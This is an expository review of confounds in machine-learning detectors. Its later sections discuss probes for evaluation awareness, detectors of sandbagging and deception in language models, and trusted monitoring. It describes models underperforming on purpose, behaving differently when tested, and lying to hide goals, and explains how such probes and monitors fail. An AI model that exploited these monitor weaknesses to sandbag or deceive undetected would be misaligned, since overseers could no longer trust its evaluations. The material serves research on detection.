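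The volunteers came from a survey that tested random samples of people in England and from the national Test and Trace service, where most people got tested because they had reported symptoms. As a result, 96% of the infected volunteers had symptoms, compared with 27% of the uninfected. Coppock and colleagues assumed that the figures for the general population were 65% and 20%. Symptoms were therefore a much better guide to infection in the study than outside it.

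A predictor that used only whether a person had any symptoms had an AUROC of 0.85 among the volunteers, as good as the neural network's.

Coppock and colleagues then matched infected and uninfected people on age, gender, recruitment programme and six yes/no items, such as cough, sore throat and asthma. This left 907 infected and 907 uninfected people in the test set, and the network's AUROC fell to 0.619 (95% confidence interval 0.594 to 0.644). In a matched set of people who joined later, it was 0.621. Training the network on matched data made little difference.

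| People tested | Any symptoms? | Audio network |
|---|---|---|
| As recruited | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Simulated general population | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Matched | 0.50 | 0.62 |

A fuller questionnaire did slightly better than the single question. In the simulated general population, a classifier that used several symptoms and facts such as age and smoking had an AUROC of 0.757. Adding the audio network's output raised this to 0.787, so the recordings contain a little extra information. Neither version was the better screening test in every scenario, because that depends on how common the infection is and how undesirable it is to isolate healthy people.

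The remaining 0.62 could still come from a confound rather than from infection itself, because matching removes only the confounds that the researchers measured, and only as precisely as they measured them. Two people who both tick "cough" may cough very differently, and infected people may tend to have worse coughs.

Coppock and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the remainder came from unmeasured confounds. They replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person, which should remove any sound unique to infection. The AUROC of a simpler classifier fell from 0.60 to 0.55, still above the 0.50 expected by chance. They interpret the remaining performance above chance as a sign of other confounds, such as the recording environment, but call the results inconclusive. That caution seems right, because some uninfected people had other illnesses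 that may sound like COVID-19, so a real effect of infection could also remain after the replacement.

Matching on symptoms also changes what is being measured. COVID-19 causes coughs, so a detector that responds to coughs is partly responding to an effect of the infection, and matching on coughs removes that effect. Coppock and colleagues did this deliberately, because a cough is easier to record with a questionnaire than with a microphone, and they wanted to know whether the recordings contain a sign of infection that people can't report themselves. The 0.62 measures how well the detector finds such a sign, so it understates how much infection affects the voice overall. The matched group was also unusual, since 93% had symptoms, compared with about 21% of the general population they modelled.

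### Race from medical images

Sometimes the suspected confounds explain very little. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, a task radiologists widely assume to be almost impossible. The networks had AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, and 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from datasets they had not been trained on.

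The obvious suspects were body build and disease, which differ on average between racial groups and show up on scans. But predictors that used only these confounds did badly:

- Body-mass index: at most 0.55.
- The diagnoses attached to the X-rays: at most 0.61.
- Age, sex, disease and body build together: at most 0.65, compared with over 0.95 for the X-rays.
- Breast density and age: 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the mammograms.

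Stratifying the patients led to the same conclusion. The networks scored 0.92 to 0.99 within groups of patients with similar body-mass index, and 0.91 to 0.95 among patients whose X-rays showed no disease.

The gap between 0.65 and 0.95 is large, whereas in the COVID-19 study there was no gap before matching. But the score of a confound-only predictor is closer to a minimum than a maximum for what the confound could contribute, because the predictor uses only recorded information. An X-ray shows the shape of the chest, for example, so it may reveal more about body build than body-mass index, which is a single number. When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUROC was only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. A smaller training set might explain this, but disease may also have mattered more than the diagnosis labels suggest.

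They next looked for where in the image the information was. A low-pass filter removes fine detail and leaves a blur, while a high-pass filter removes the broad shapes and leaves fine texture. Networks trained on high-pass images still did well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays. AUROCs were still about 0.95 after they clipped the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density. In most cases, networks did nearly as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. Added noise lowered the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

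These tests make it unlikely that the networks relied on one local marker, such as a label in the corner of the image, but they are much weaker evidence against a confound that affects the whole image. For example, if technicians used different exposure settings for different patients, the difference could remain after both cropping and filtering. A better check was to train networks on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, and those networks also did well. But settings can vary on one machine too, and Gichoya and colleagues say only that imaging was "presumably" independent of race in two of their datasets. Race is clearly predictable from these images, and the recorded confounds don't explain why, but the study never identified the feature the networks use.

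Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained a network on heart ultrasound videos from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, but it distinguished white patients from others with an AUROC of only 0.59 on the most informative view of the heart. A simple model that used a list of the patients' other illnesses instead of the videos reached 0.62.

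Duffy and colleagues then built datasets in which sex was related to race to varying degrees. When men made up half of each racial group, the AUROC for race was 0.57. As the datasets moved towards one in which all the white patients were men and all the others were women, it approached 0.84, about what the network achieved at detecting sex. A network can therefore appear to detect race by detecting sex, but this doesn't show that the X-ray networks did so, because the X-ray study found that age, sex and disease together predicted race poorly. Duffy and colleagues also decline to extend their findings to other kinds of scan.

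### Splitting by person

A person's identity can also act as a confound. The Cedars-Sinai dataset had 433,469 videos of 30,762 patients, or about 14 per patient. A random split of the videos would have put most patients in both the training and the test data. A network could then have recognised an individual heart and repeated its label from training. Duffy and colleagues avoided this by keeping all of a patient's videos in the same part of the split.

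This mistake is easy to make in lie detection from courtroom video. Suppose a dataset has ten clips of each of 12 witnesses, six of whom lie in every clip and six of whom always tell the truth. If the clips are split randomly into training and test sets, a program that only recognises faces would score close to 100%. Splitting by witness prevents this, but the dataset still has only 12 independent cases, not 120.

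With so few people, other confounds arise easily. If five of the six liars are women and five of the six truthful witnesses are men, guessing from sex alone is right for 10 of the 12, or 83%. Chance alone would produce a sex imbalance at least that large about 8% of the time, and a video also reveals age, accent, clothing and the courtroom. One of these could well be related to lying, and splitting by witness wouldn't remove that relationship. A researcher would have to report how well each of these features predicts the label by itself.

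Likewise, if researchers keep each hospital's data entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, a network can't score better on the test by recognising a hospital it saw in training.

### The partial confounder test

Matching is awkward when a confound is a continuous quantity, such as head movement, because hardly any two people have exactly the same value. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* proposes a test that avoids this problem. With y for the label, ŷ for the detector's prediction and c for the confound, the null hypothesis is

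H₀: ŷ ⊥ c | y, which means P(ŷ, c | y) = P(ŷ | y) · P(c | y).

In words, among people with the same label, the prediction is unrelated to the confound. The test has four steps:

1. Estimate how the confound is distributed for each value of the label.
2. Shuffle the confound values between people many times, in a way that preserves their relationship with the label but breaks any further link with the predictions.
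3. Calculate how much of the variation in the predictions the confound explains (R²), for the real values and for each shuffled copy.
4. Take as the p-value the share of shuffled copies whose R² is at least as high as the real one.

For the 1,000 people, this is roughly like shuffling the cue among the 500 with the trait and, separately, among the 500 without it. Detector A's output matches the real cue perfectly and no shuffled copy comes close, so the p-value is near zero. Detector B's output is no more related to the real cue than to the shuffled copies, so the test doesn't flag B, even though its output correlates with the cue across the whole group.

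The test doesn't require retraining the detector or assuming anything about how its predictions are distributed, but it does need enough people. In an earlier version of the same paper, *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling*, Spisak (2021) simulated a confound that accounted for about 4% of the variation in the predictions. The test detected it at least 94% of the time with 1,000 people, but less than half the time with 50. A high p-value from a small study is therefore weak evidence that a detector is unconfounded.

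Spisak also used the test on a model that predicts intelligence from brain scans and found that the scan date was a confound, which few people would have suspected. The model predicted higher scores for people scanned later in the project, even after accounting for their actual scores. Perhaps the kind of person who volunteered had changed over time. The test could reveal this only because someone had recorded the dates and thought to check them.

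A low p-value can be misleading too. Suppose sicker patients move more in the scanner, and a detector gives them higher scores because their disease is more advanced. Among patients, its predictions will then correlate with movement, even though the detector doesn't use movement. A yes/no diagnosis doesn't capture severity, so the test can't distinguish a detector that uses severity from one that uses movement.

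When the confound and the label always agree, as in Wu and Zhang's photographs, the test cannot work because shuffling the confound within each group changes nothing. Matching also fails because it requires non-criminals with police photographs, and there are none.

### Regressing the confound out

Many researchers try to remove the confound before they train the detector. For each feature, they fit a linear regression that predicts the feature from the confounds, then subtract the prediction: X_CR = X − X̂. They train the detector on what is left. To keep the test fair, they have to fit these regressions on the training data alone and then apply them to the test data.

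Regressing out a confound often lowers a model's score, but the drop is not a reliable measure of how much the confound contributed to the original score. In an example from Spisak, a model that diagnosed autism from brain scans had an AUROC of 0.71, and the partial confounder test showed that its predictions depended on head movement. Regressing out head movement lowered the AUROC to 0.59. But the predictions became more closely related to movement, with R² rising from 0.11 to 0.36, and the relationship reversed direction.

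Spisak then used the full confounder test, whose null hypothesis is ŷ ⊥ y | c. This tests whether the predictions contain information about the diagnosis that the confound doesn't, so a low p-value is good here. The original model passed (p < 0.0001), but the "corrected" one failed (p = 0.1). This may be because movement is related to autism in many ways, so subtracting it also removed real signs of autism. A different correction method, ComBat, left no detectable dependence on movement and an AUROC of 0.70. Correcting for the same confound therefore lowered the AUROC by 0.12 with subtraction but only 0.01 with ComBat.

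Researchers who are unsure which variables are confounds often regress out every variable they have. Sinha and Raamana (2025) argue against this in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, because adjusting for a variable can help or harm depending on the dataset.

Regressing out a confound can also put it into the data. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) studied a model that detects attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 features of people's speech. The 126 people in the dataset also had depression scores, which were strongly correlated with ADHD. The AUROC was 0.71 without correction, 0.86 after the researchers regressed out age, sex, education and depression, and 0.91 after they regressed out depression alone.

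Hamdan and colleagues tested whether the AUROC had risen because depression had been hiding a real signal in the speech features. They shuffled each speech feature between people, which destroys any information about ADHD, and then regressed out depression as before. The AUROC was still 0.84, so the information about ADHD must have come from the depression scores.

This is easiest to see with a yes/no feature, coded as 1 or 0. Suppose its average is 0.50 among depressed people and 0.48 among everyone else, so it barely predicts depression. Regressing the feature on depression subtracts each group's average from its members' values. Depressed people then have a value of 0.50 or −0.50, and everyone else has 0.52 or −0.48. A decision tree, which splits data at exact thresholds, can now identify every depressed person from this one feature. The correction also uses the depression status of people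 in the test set, so the tree can identify the depressed people there too.

The ADHD features were continuous, and Hamdan and colleagues attribute the leakage there to skewed distributions, which regression can shift apart in a similar way. They found leakage with decision trees, random forests and neural networks, but not with linear models. They recommend comparing scores with and without the correction and, if the correction raises the score, repeating the analysis with shuffled features. The shuffled features can fail to reveal leakage, as happened in one of their simulations.

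Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) describe running into the problem in *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*. They tried to predict 66 measures of mental performance from features such as pitch and loudness in speech recordings of 231 healthy people. Only two measures, both completion times on a test of connecting numbers and letters in order, were reasonably predictable, with R² of 0.26 and 0.21 after the researchers regressed out sex, age and education. They expected the scores to be higher without this adjustment, but they were lower.

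Kuhles and colleagues shuffled the speech features 1,000 times and reran the analysis each time. For the first measure, a fifth of the shuffled versions did at least as well as the real one (p = 0.20), so the result is no evidence that speech contributed anything. For the second, fewer than 2% did (p = 0.017), which suggests that speech contributed something. The researchers write that without this check, they would have explained the original scores by saying that speaking and connecting the numbers both depend on attention and working memory, and earlier studies would have supported that explanation.

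## Changing the input while holding the trait fixed

When matching fails because the confound and the label always agree, experimenters can create cases where they differ, as Roder and Schweighofer did with their birds. Experimenters can change the cue and leave the trait alone, or remove the trait and leave the cue, then check whether the detector's output changes with the cue or the trait. This is much easier with text than with faces or lungs, because anyone can rewrite a prompt, so the clearest examples come from language models.

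### Removing the part that should matter

One design deletes the part of the input that the answer is supposed to depend on and checks whether a model trained on the rest can still find the answer. Researchers call this model a partial-input baseline. The idea caught on in 2018 through natural language inference, a standard task for language models. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Because the label describes how the two sentences relate, the hypothesis alone should be of little use in predicting it.

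In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a network on only the hypotheses from ten datasets. It beat the rule of always giving the most common label on six of them and did no better on the other four. On SNLI, the largest dataset, its accuracy was 69%, compared with 34% for that rule. On another, it reached 87%, while the best published system, which read both the premise and the hypothesis, had reached 81%.

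Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67% on SNLI with a simple text classifier and traced this result to the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the sentences. The workers had read a photo caption and made up one hypothesis for each label. To contradict a caption, they wrote "nobody" or "no", said that someone was sleeping, or brought in a cat, probably because so many captions were about dogs. To write something the caption entailed, they replaced "dog" with "animal" and "beach" with "outdoors". For neutral sentences, they added a detail or a purpose, which also made those sentences longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since they included an example in which two dogs in a field became "animals outdoors".

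Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into "Easy" ones, which their classifier had labeled correctly from the hypothesis, and "Hard" ones, which it had mislabeled. The best of three published models scored 93.4% on the Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones. The gap suggests, as they concluded, that such models rely heavily on the giveaways. But a model that used exactly the same cues as the classifier would have scored 0% on the Hard items, so the best model must also have used something else, presumably the premise.

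Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether NLI models ignore the premise. They picked items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labeled correctly, then rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. For example, the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicts a premise that puts her in a green field, but follows from one that puts her in the Sahara. A model that ignores the premise has to give the same answer both times.

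The model they tested had learned from the ordinary, flawed data and had seen both sentences. It was right on about 73% of 300 edited SNLI items, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set, and on about 75% of 300 items from a related task, so it did use the premise. But when the edit turned a neutral item into an entailment, the model was right only 42% of the time, which doesn't fit the paper's statement that accuracy was consistently above 70%. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain the added details that Gururangan and colleagues described, and those cues may have outweighed the new premise. A few of the errors may also be the editors' mistakes, since one editor wrote the new premises, the other labeled the results blind, and their agreement was substantial but not perfect.

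Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a successful partial-input baseline is a warning that a model might be ignoring the rest of the input, but doesn't prove that it is. The same was true of the symptom question in the COVID-19 study.

#### When the baseline fails

A dataset can contain a confound even if a partial-input baseline scores no better than chance. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by building a dataset with a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Word A in the premise means entailment if the hypothesis contains B, contradiction if it contains F, and neutral if it contains D. The other code words work the same way, so each appears equally often with every label. A model that sees only one of the two sentences learns nothing about the label from its code word, but a model that sees both can score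 100% without understanding either sentence.

They also found a milder case in SNLI. A hypothesis-only model was right on 70.1% of items. Adding a single word, the last noun of the premise, raised this to 74.6%, and the model with the extra word solved 15% of the items the first model had missed. In one of these, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying. The model answered "contradiction", apparently because children in captions that mention cameras are usually smiling.

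Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra noun seems useless to a human reader, but that is debatable. People do smile at cameras, so someone who had to guess from only the noun and the hypothesis might well give the same answer. In another of their examples, the noun "train" is plainly relevant to a hypothesis about a boy playing with toys. Some of the 15% is therefore probably ordinary inference from limited evidence. The constructed dataset makes the point without this problem.

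They argue more generally that nobody can list all the shortcuts a model might use. If someone could write down every test a model had to pass, the list would amount to a program that solves the task. This limit applies to every design in which a researcher chooses which cue to change.

Gururangan and colleagues think it would be better to balance each cue across the labels than to delete the suspicious examples. They point out that if someone removes every contradiction containing "no", the word will appear mostly in the other two classes, and a model can learn that "no" means the sentences don't contradict each other.

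### Crossing trait and cue

Balancing one cue across two labels gives a table with four cells: trait and cue, trait only, cue only, and neither. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built such a table to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested rather than used. Safety researchers care about this ability because a model that has it may behave differently when tested, which would make the tests a poor guide to its behavior in use.

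Much of the evidence for evaluation awareness comes from probes that separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. Benchmark questions have a distinctive layout, often with four lettered options, that user requests rarely share. The usual training data therefore contain only two of the four combinations of source and layout.

Devbunova took the benchmark questions from three well-known collections of exam and word problems, and the user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. To add user requests in benchmark format, she had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite suitable ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. To add tests in conversational format, she took the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations. The probes used Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token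 of each prompt.

The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe labeled as tests. The first two columns of figures show what a perfect test detector and a perfect format detector would produce.

| Prompts | Ideal test detector | Ideal format detector | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines of test dialogues | 100 | 0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
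| User requests | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests in benchmark format | 0 | 100 | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe matches the format detector almost exactly. The last two rows give the most convincing comparison, because the requests in the last row are rewrites of requests like those in the row above. Changing the format raised the share labeled as tests from 0% to 94.5%. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure left the share at about 0%, so the probe was responding to the layout rather than to a serious tone. Length is also an unlikely explanation, since Devbunova had matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and user requests in the training data. The results were nearly the same at every layer she reports.

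When rewriting the prompts, DeepSeek sometimes filled in an answer along with the question, which made the prompts look less like tests. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the usual probe labeled only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. If she had left them in, she would have underestimated how much the probe depended on format.

The 94.5% is less clearly a mistake. The label "user request" records where a prompt came from, but the model receives only the text, and a sensible reader would guess that a request recast as a question with four options was a test. The probe could be defended as a good measure of how much a prompt looks like a test. That is a weaker claim than that it detects evaluation awareness, though, and such a probe would not help with tests that look like ordinary conversation.

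The second row is weaker evidence against the usual probe than it appears. An opening line from a MuTual dialogue doesn't include the question that makes the item a test, so the probe may have nothing to detect. Devbunova describes these lines as an approximation.

#### What the repaired probe may have learned

The probe trained on all four cells appears to succeed. It labels 7.2% of the reformatted requests as tests, down from 94.5%, and identifies all of the MuTual lines. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the underlying concept once format no longer predicts the label.

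But every user request in the repaired dataset comes from ShareGPT, either directly or through DeepSeek's rewriting, and none of the tests do, so a prompt's source still predicts its label perfectly. Bowyer and colleagues' rule against taking each label's images from a different source would exclude this dataset if it applied to text. A probe could produce the results in the last column of the table by learning what ShareGPT users tend to ask about, without representing anything about testing.

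The perfect score on the MuTual lines makes this more likely. If those lines contain little sign of a test, a probe that gets all of them right has probably learned to recognise MuTual. The lines are also shorter than the other prompts, because Devbunova matched lengths only for the original pair of cells.

She also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether a model will help with harmful requests, and neither probe labeled any of them as a test. A detector of the general concept should have caught some. This is what one would expect if the probes had learned particular sources, but it isn't decisive, since many of the harmful requests could also have come from real users.

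The probe could also use DeepSeek's style as a cue. DeepSeek wrote all the user requests that are in benchmark format but none of the benchmark questions, so its wording distinguishes the two groups among prompts with that layout. Devbunova could remove this cue by having DeepSeek rewrite the benchmark questions too. She would also have to keep each request and its rewrite on the same side of the split between training and test data, for the same reason that Duffy and colleagues kept each patient's videos together. Removing the source cue would require user requests from several collections, with at least one left out of the probe's training data.

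### Matched prompts

Researchers can also avoid the source problem by writing both versions of each prompt themselves. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one says that the model is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The probe is the average difference between the model's activations on the two:

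v = (1/16) Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

Here a(xᵢ⁺) is the activation at the last token of the i-th prompt about a user, and a(xᵢ⁻) is the same for the i-th prompt about an evaluator. A new prompt's score is how far its activation points along v, so a low score means the prompt looks like a test. The two prompts in each pair have the same topic, style and length, so these largely cancel out.

Heidari and colleagues tested the probe on 100 real user requests from the WildChat collection and 100 questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In all six models they studied, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer. They acknowledge that the two sets of prompts differ in topic, style and length, but argue that a probe built from matched pairs is unlikely to depend on such differences.

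That is a reasonable argument, and it gives their probe an advantage over Devbunova's repaired one, which learned from data where source and label coincided. But a direction can line up with a difference in style by accident. The result also varied a lot between layers, and at several layers of the Olmo models the AUROC was below 0.5, so the probe tended to rank the tests as more like ordinary use. Random directions didn't separate the prompts in the same way, which makes pure luck a less likely explanation, but this doesn't show which difference between WildChat and MASK the probe picked up.

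The pairs also state outright who is talking to the model. A probe built from them may therefore respond to words about users and evaluators, rather than to the model inferring from indirect signs that it is being tested.

*eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case where this seems to have happened. Its writer used the same Llama model as Devbunova and put each question into all four cells, so neither source nor format could predict the label. A short phrase marked each question as either a test or real use. At layer 24, the probe separated new questions with the old phrases almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.99. Because the probe had learned the phrases, its AUROC fell to 0.635 with new ones, about as good as random directions or a predictor that used only prompt length or format.

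Earlier layers did much better with the new phrases, scoring 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.90 at layer 12. So the model seems to represent something more general about the framing, but a researcher who chose the layer with the best ordinary score would have missed it. The crossed design had removed format as a cue but made the marker phrases a new one. Testing on new questions couldn't reveal this because the phrases stayed the same.

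### Honest and deceptive text from the same model

A model that sandbags, meaning it deliberately performs below its ability on a test, is in effect lying about what it can do, so a lie detector might catch it. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tried this in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, using probes trained on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text. Such probes need only the model's written output, not its activations.

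The probes caught 89% of the sandbagging (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%) when the evaluation mixed texts from different models, but 2% (0% to 8%) when the honest and the deceptive text came from the same model. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to the probes having learned which model wrote a text.

Good evidence supports this explanation. The probes were also highly accurate at separating one model's honest text from another's, where there was no deception to detect.

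The deceptive texts may still contain some sign of deception, even though the probe caught only 2% of them. If a probe's threshold falls between two models' styles, everything one model writes may land on the same side of it, even if that model's deceptive texts score slightly higher than its honest ones. An AUROC calculated separately for each model would show whether they do. But a probe that misses 98% of cases is useless as a working detector, and this failure couldn't have been predicted from the 89%.

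Lin and colleagues found a similar problem with trusted monitoring, in which a model that developers trust rates how suspicious another model's answers are. The ratings mostly followed whether an answer was right, with a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion. Because sandbagging models and weak models both give wrong answers, a monitor that treats errors as suspicious will mistake weak models for models that are hiding their ability.

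They draw three rules for anyone who tests a sandbagging detector:

- Compare honest and deceptive text from the same model.
- Control for whether the answers are correct.
- Run the detector on honest text from different models, where it should find no difference.

Following the second rule removes part of the effect, because models sandbag by giving wrong answers. Matching on coughs did much the same in the COVID-19 study. But the comparison still tests what matters here, which is whether a detector can tell sandbagging from ordinary mistakes, since the test score already shows that a model answered badly.

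Lin and colleagues report better results with cross-context consistency, a method introduced in *Same Question, Different Lies*. The tester asks the same question in several paraphrased forms, converts the answers into embeddings, and measures the average distance between them. The idea is that a model that really lacks an ability gets confused in the same way each time, while one that is pretending has to decide each time how to look weak, and those decisions are inconsistent.

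The method needs no training examples, so it can't learn to recognise a particular model from them. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it caught 67% of the sandbagging at a false positive rate of 5%. That detection rate is far better than 2%, but if only one model in 100 were sandbagging, about 12% of the models it flagged would actually be doing so. The method also depends on real inability being consistent. A model that doesn't know the answer may guess, and its guesses could change with the wording of the question. The hardest negative control would therefore be an honest model that guesses a lot.

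### False statements without deception

A negative control for a lie detector needs text that resembles a lie but has no intent to deceive behind it. In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) wrote eight sets of such prompts to test two existing deception probes for Llama-3.3-70B. Earlier researchers had trained one probe on statements that the model completed under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other on scenes in which the model played characters with a reason to lie.

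In some of the new prompts, the model says openly false things, such as sarcastic remarks about the Mona Lisa or, in a game of "wrong answers only", a description of the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for dancing vines. In others, it speaks as a visiting alien or a medieval peasant, who may be wrong without meaning to mislead anyone. In the rest, it repeats someone else's lie, either as an actor rehearsing a student's made-up excuse or because it was asked to translate or paraphrase a liar's words. The model isn't deceiving anyone in these prompts, so every flag is a false positive.

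- Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactual statements and recital: 87% to 100% for both probes.
- Medieval peasant: 96% for the probe trained on role-play, 4% for the one trained on instructions.
- Alien, paraphrase and translation: below 36% for both.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, false statements, or text about deception, and can't distinguish a lie from an actor's line. The best evidence for this is that the probes flag nearly all of the recitals, in which the actor says the same words as the liar and only the situation differs.

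The lower rates are harder to interpret, because they may not mean that the probes detected that a translator isn't lying. The probes score each token of the response, and Gupta and colleagues average these scores. In their examples, the translation and the paraphrase come with honest remarks about the work, such as an assurance that the tone is the same. Those remarks could lower the average even if the probe detected nothing about intent. The alien example has a different weakness. The alien correctly names Russia as a very large country, and if many of its other answers are also true, a probe that only detects falsehood will pass that test too.

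The developers of the probe trained on instructions used unfinished statements, leaving out the last five tokens, while the stress tests used complete responses. This difference may explain some of the probe's errors.

High false positive rates show that the probes would be unreliable at the threshold Gupta and colleagues used. But the stress tests contain no lies, so they can't rule out that the probes carry some information about deception. If real lies scored even higher than sarcasm, a stricter threshold might separate them. Checking this would require adding matched lies to the same test, for instance by pairing the student's rehearsed excuse with the same excuse told to a real teacher, and calculating an AUROC.

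Gupta and colleagues say their results may not apply to other probes or models. They recommend that anyone claiming to detect deceptive intent include negative controls, and they suggest hallucinations as well as sarcasm, since a model that hallucinates says something false without intending to mislead. A probe that passed all eight of their tests could still fail a hallucination test.

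## Testing a detector on data it was not built from

In a transfer test, researchers train a detector on one dataset and test it on another that was collected differently, hoping that the confounds in the first are missing from the second. They don't have to guess which cue the detector might be exploiting, whereas rewritten prompts and negative controls only test the cues that somebody thought to change.

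How much this test reveals depends on how much the confound changes between the datasets. In the 1,000-person example, detector A uses only the cue, so its accuracy in any new population is the share of people whose cue matches their trait. If that share is 50%, A's accuracy falls to chance, which shows that A was relying on the confound. If the share is 90%, A loses only five points and still beats detector B, which responds to the trait itself and scores 75% everywhere.

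### COVID-19 from chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many of these groups had taken their positive and negative X-rays from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a detector the same way to see how well it would work on X-rays from other hospitals. Their positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays found in scientific papers and on websites, and their negative images came from 112,120 X-rays taken at one US hospital. They then tested the detector on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

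The network did well on held-out images from the first dataset, but it lost half its predictive performance on the Spanish ones. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish dataset to be less confounded, because its positive and negative images came from the same region. But when they trained a network on that dataset, it also did well on held-out Spanish images and poorly on the first dataset. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods, so an image's source still predicted its label.

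A drop in performance doesn't prove that a detector used a shortcut, so the researchers tested other explanations. Simpler models showed the same drop, so the detector's complexity probably wasn't the cause. "COVID-19" might also have meant different things in the two datasets. Papers tend to print X-rays that show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have clear lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This makes a shortcut more likely, though real signs of disease could also look different on other equipment.

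DeGrave and colleagues found more direct evidence by altering the images. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the network often highlighted the markers that label the patient's left or right side. They swapped these markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Each change was larger than those from at least 996 of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. The test used only one pair of images, but in both the network responded strongly to the style of the marker, which has nothing to do with infection.

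The performance that remained on the Spanish data could also come from confounds that both datasets share. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and differences in how patients were positioned also appeared in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of disease. That is plausible, but it assumes that confounds explain the whole drop. Their other conclusion, that a good score on outside data isn't enough to rule out shortcuts, doesn't depend on that assumption.

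*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a later search for particular shortcuts in such datasets, using classifiers each built to detect one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. The sharpness and contrast classifiers could tell positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, an early open dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. When such a classifier fails on a dataset, the failure rules out only the confound it was built to detect, as with any predictor that uses only the confound.

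### Probes trained on instructed lies

To be useful, lie detectors for language models have to work on lies unlike the ones they were trained on. Researchers can easily get a model to lie by telling it to, but they have few examples of a capable model lying to hide its own goals. They therefore have to train detectors on instructed lies and hope that the detectors also work on lies a model tells to hide its goals.

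*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a detector that asks a model a fixed set of unrelated yes/no questions after a suspected lie. A simple classifier then predicts from the answers whether the model lied. Its developers trained it only on lies that GPT-3.5 was prompted to tell. It was nearly perfect on kinds of questions left out of its training and worked on other models without retraining. But *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that its AUROC was only 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal.

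Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, used the model's activations instead. Theirs is the instruction-trained probe for Llama-3.3-70B that later flagged almost all the sarcasm in Gupta and colleagues' stress tests. They trained it as follows:

1. Take a simple statement of fact, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Present it as the model's own answer twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
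3. Cut the last five tokens, so that the statement usually stops before it becomes true or false ("The blue whale is the...").
4. Train a linear classifier on the activations at one layer to tell which instruction the model had received.

To score a new response, they average the probe's output over its tokens:

s = (1/T) Σ (w · hₜ + b)

Here T is the number of tokens, hₜ is the activations at token t, and w and b are the weights learned in training. The probe flags the response if s is above a threshold, set so that it flags 1% of ordinary chat responses.

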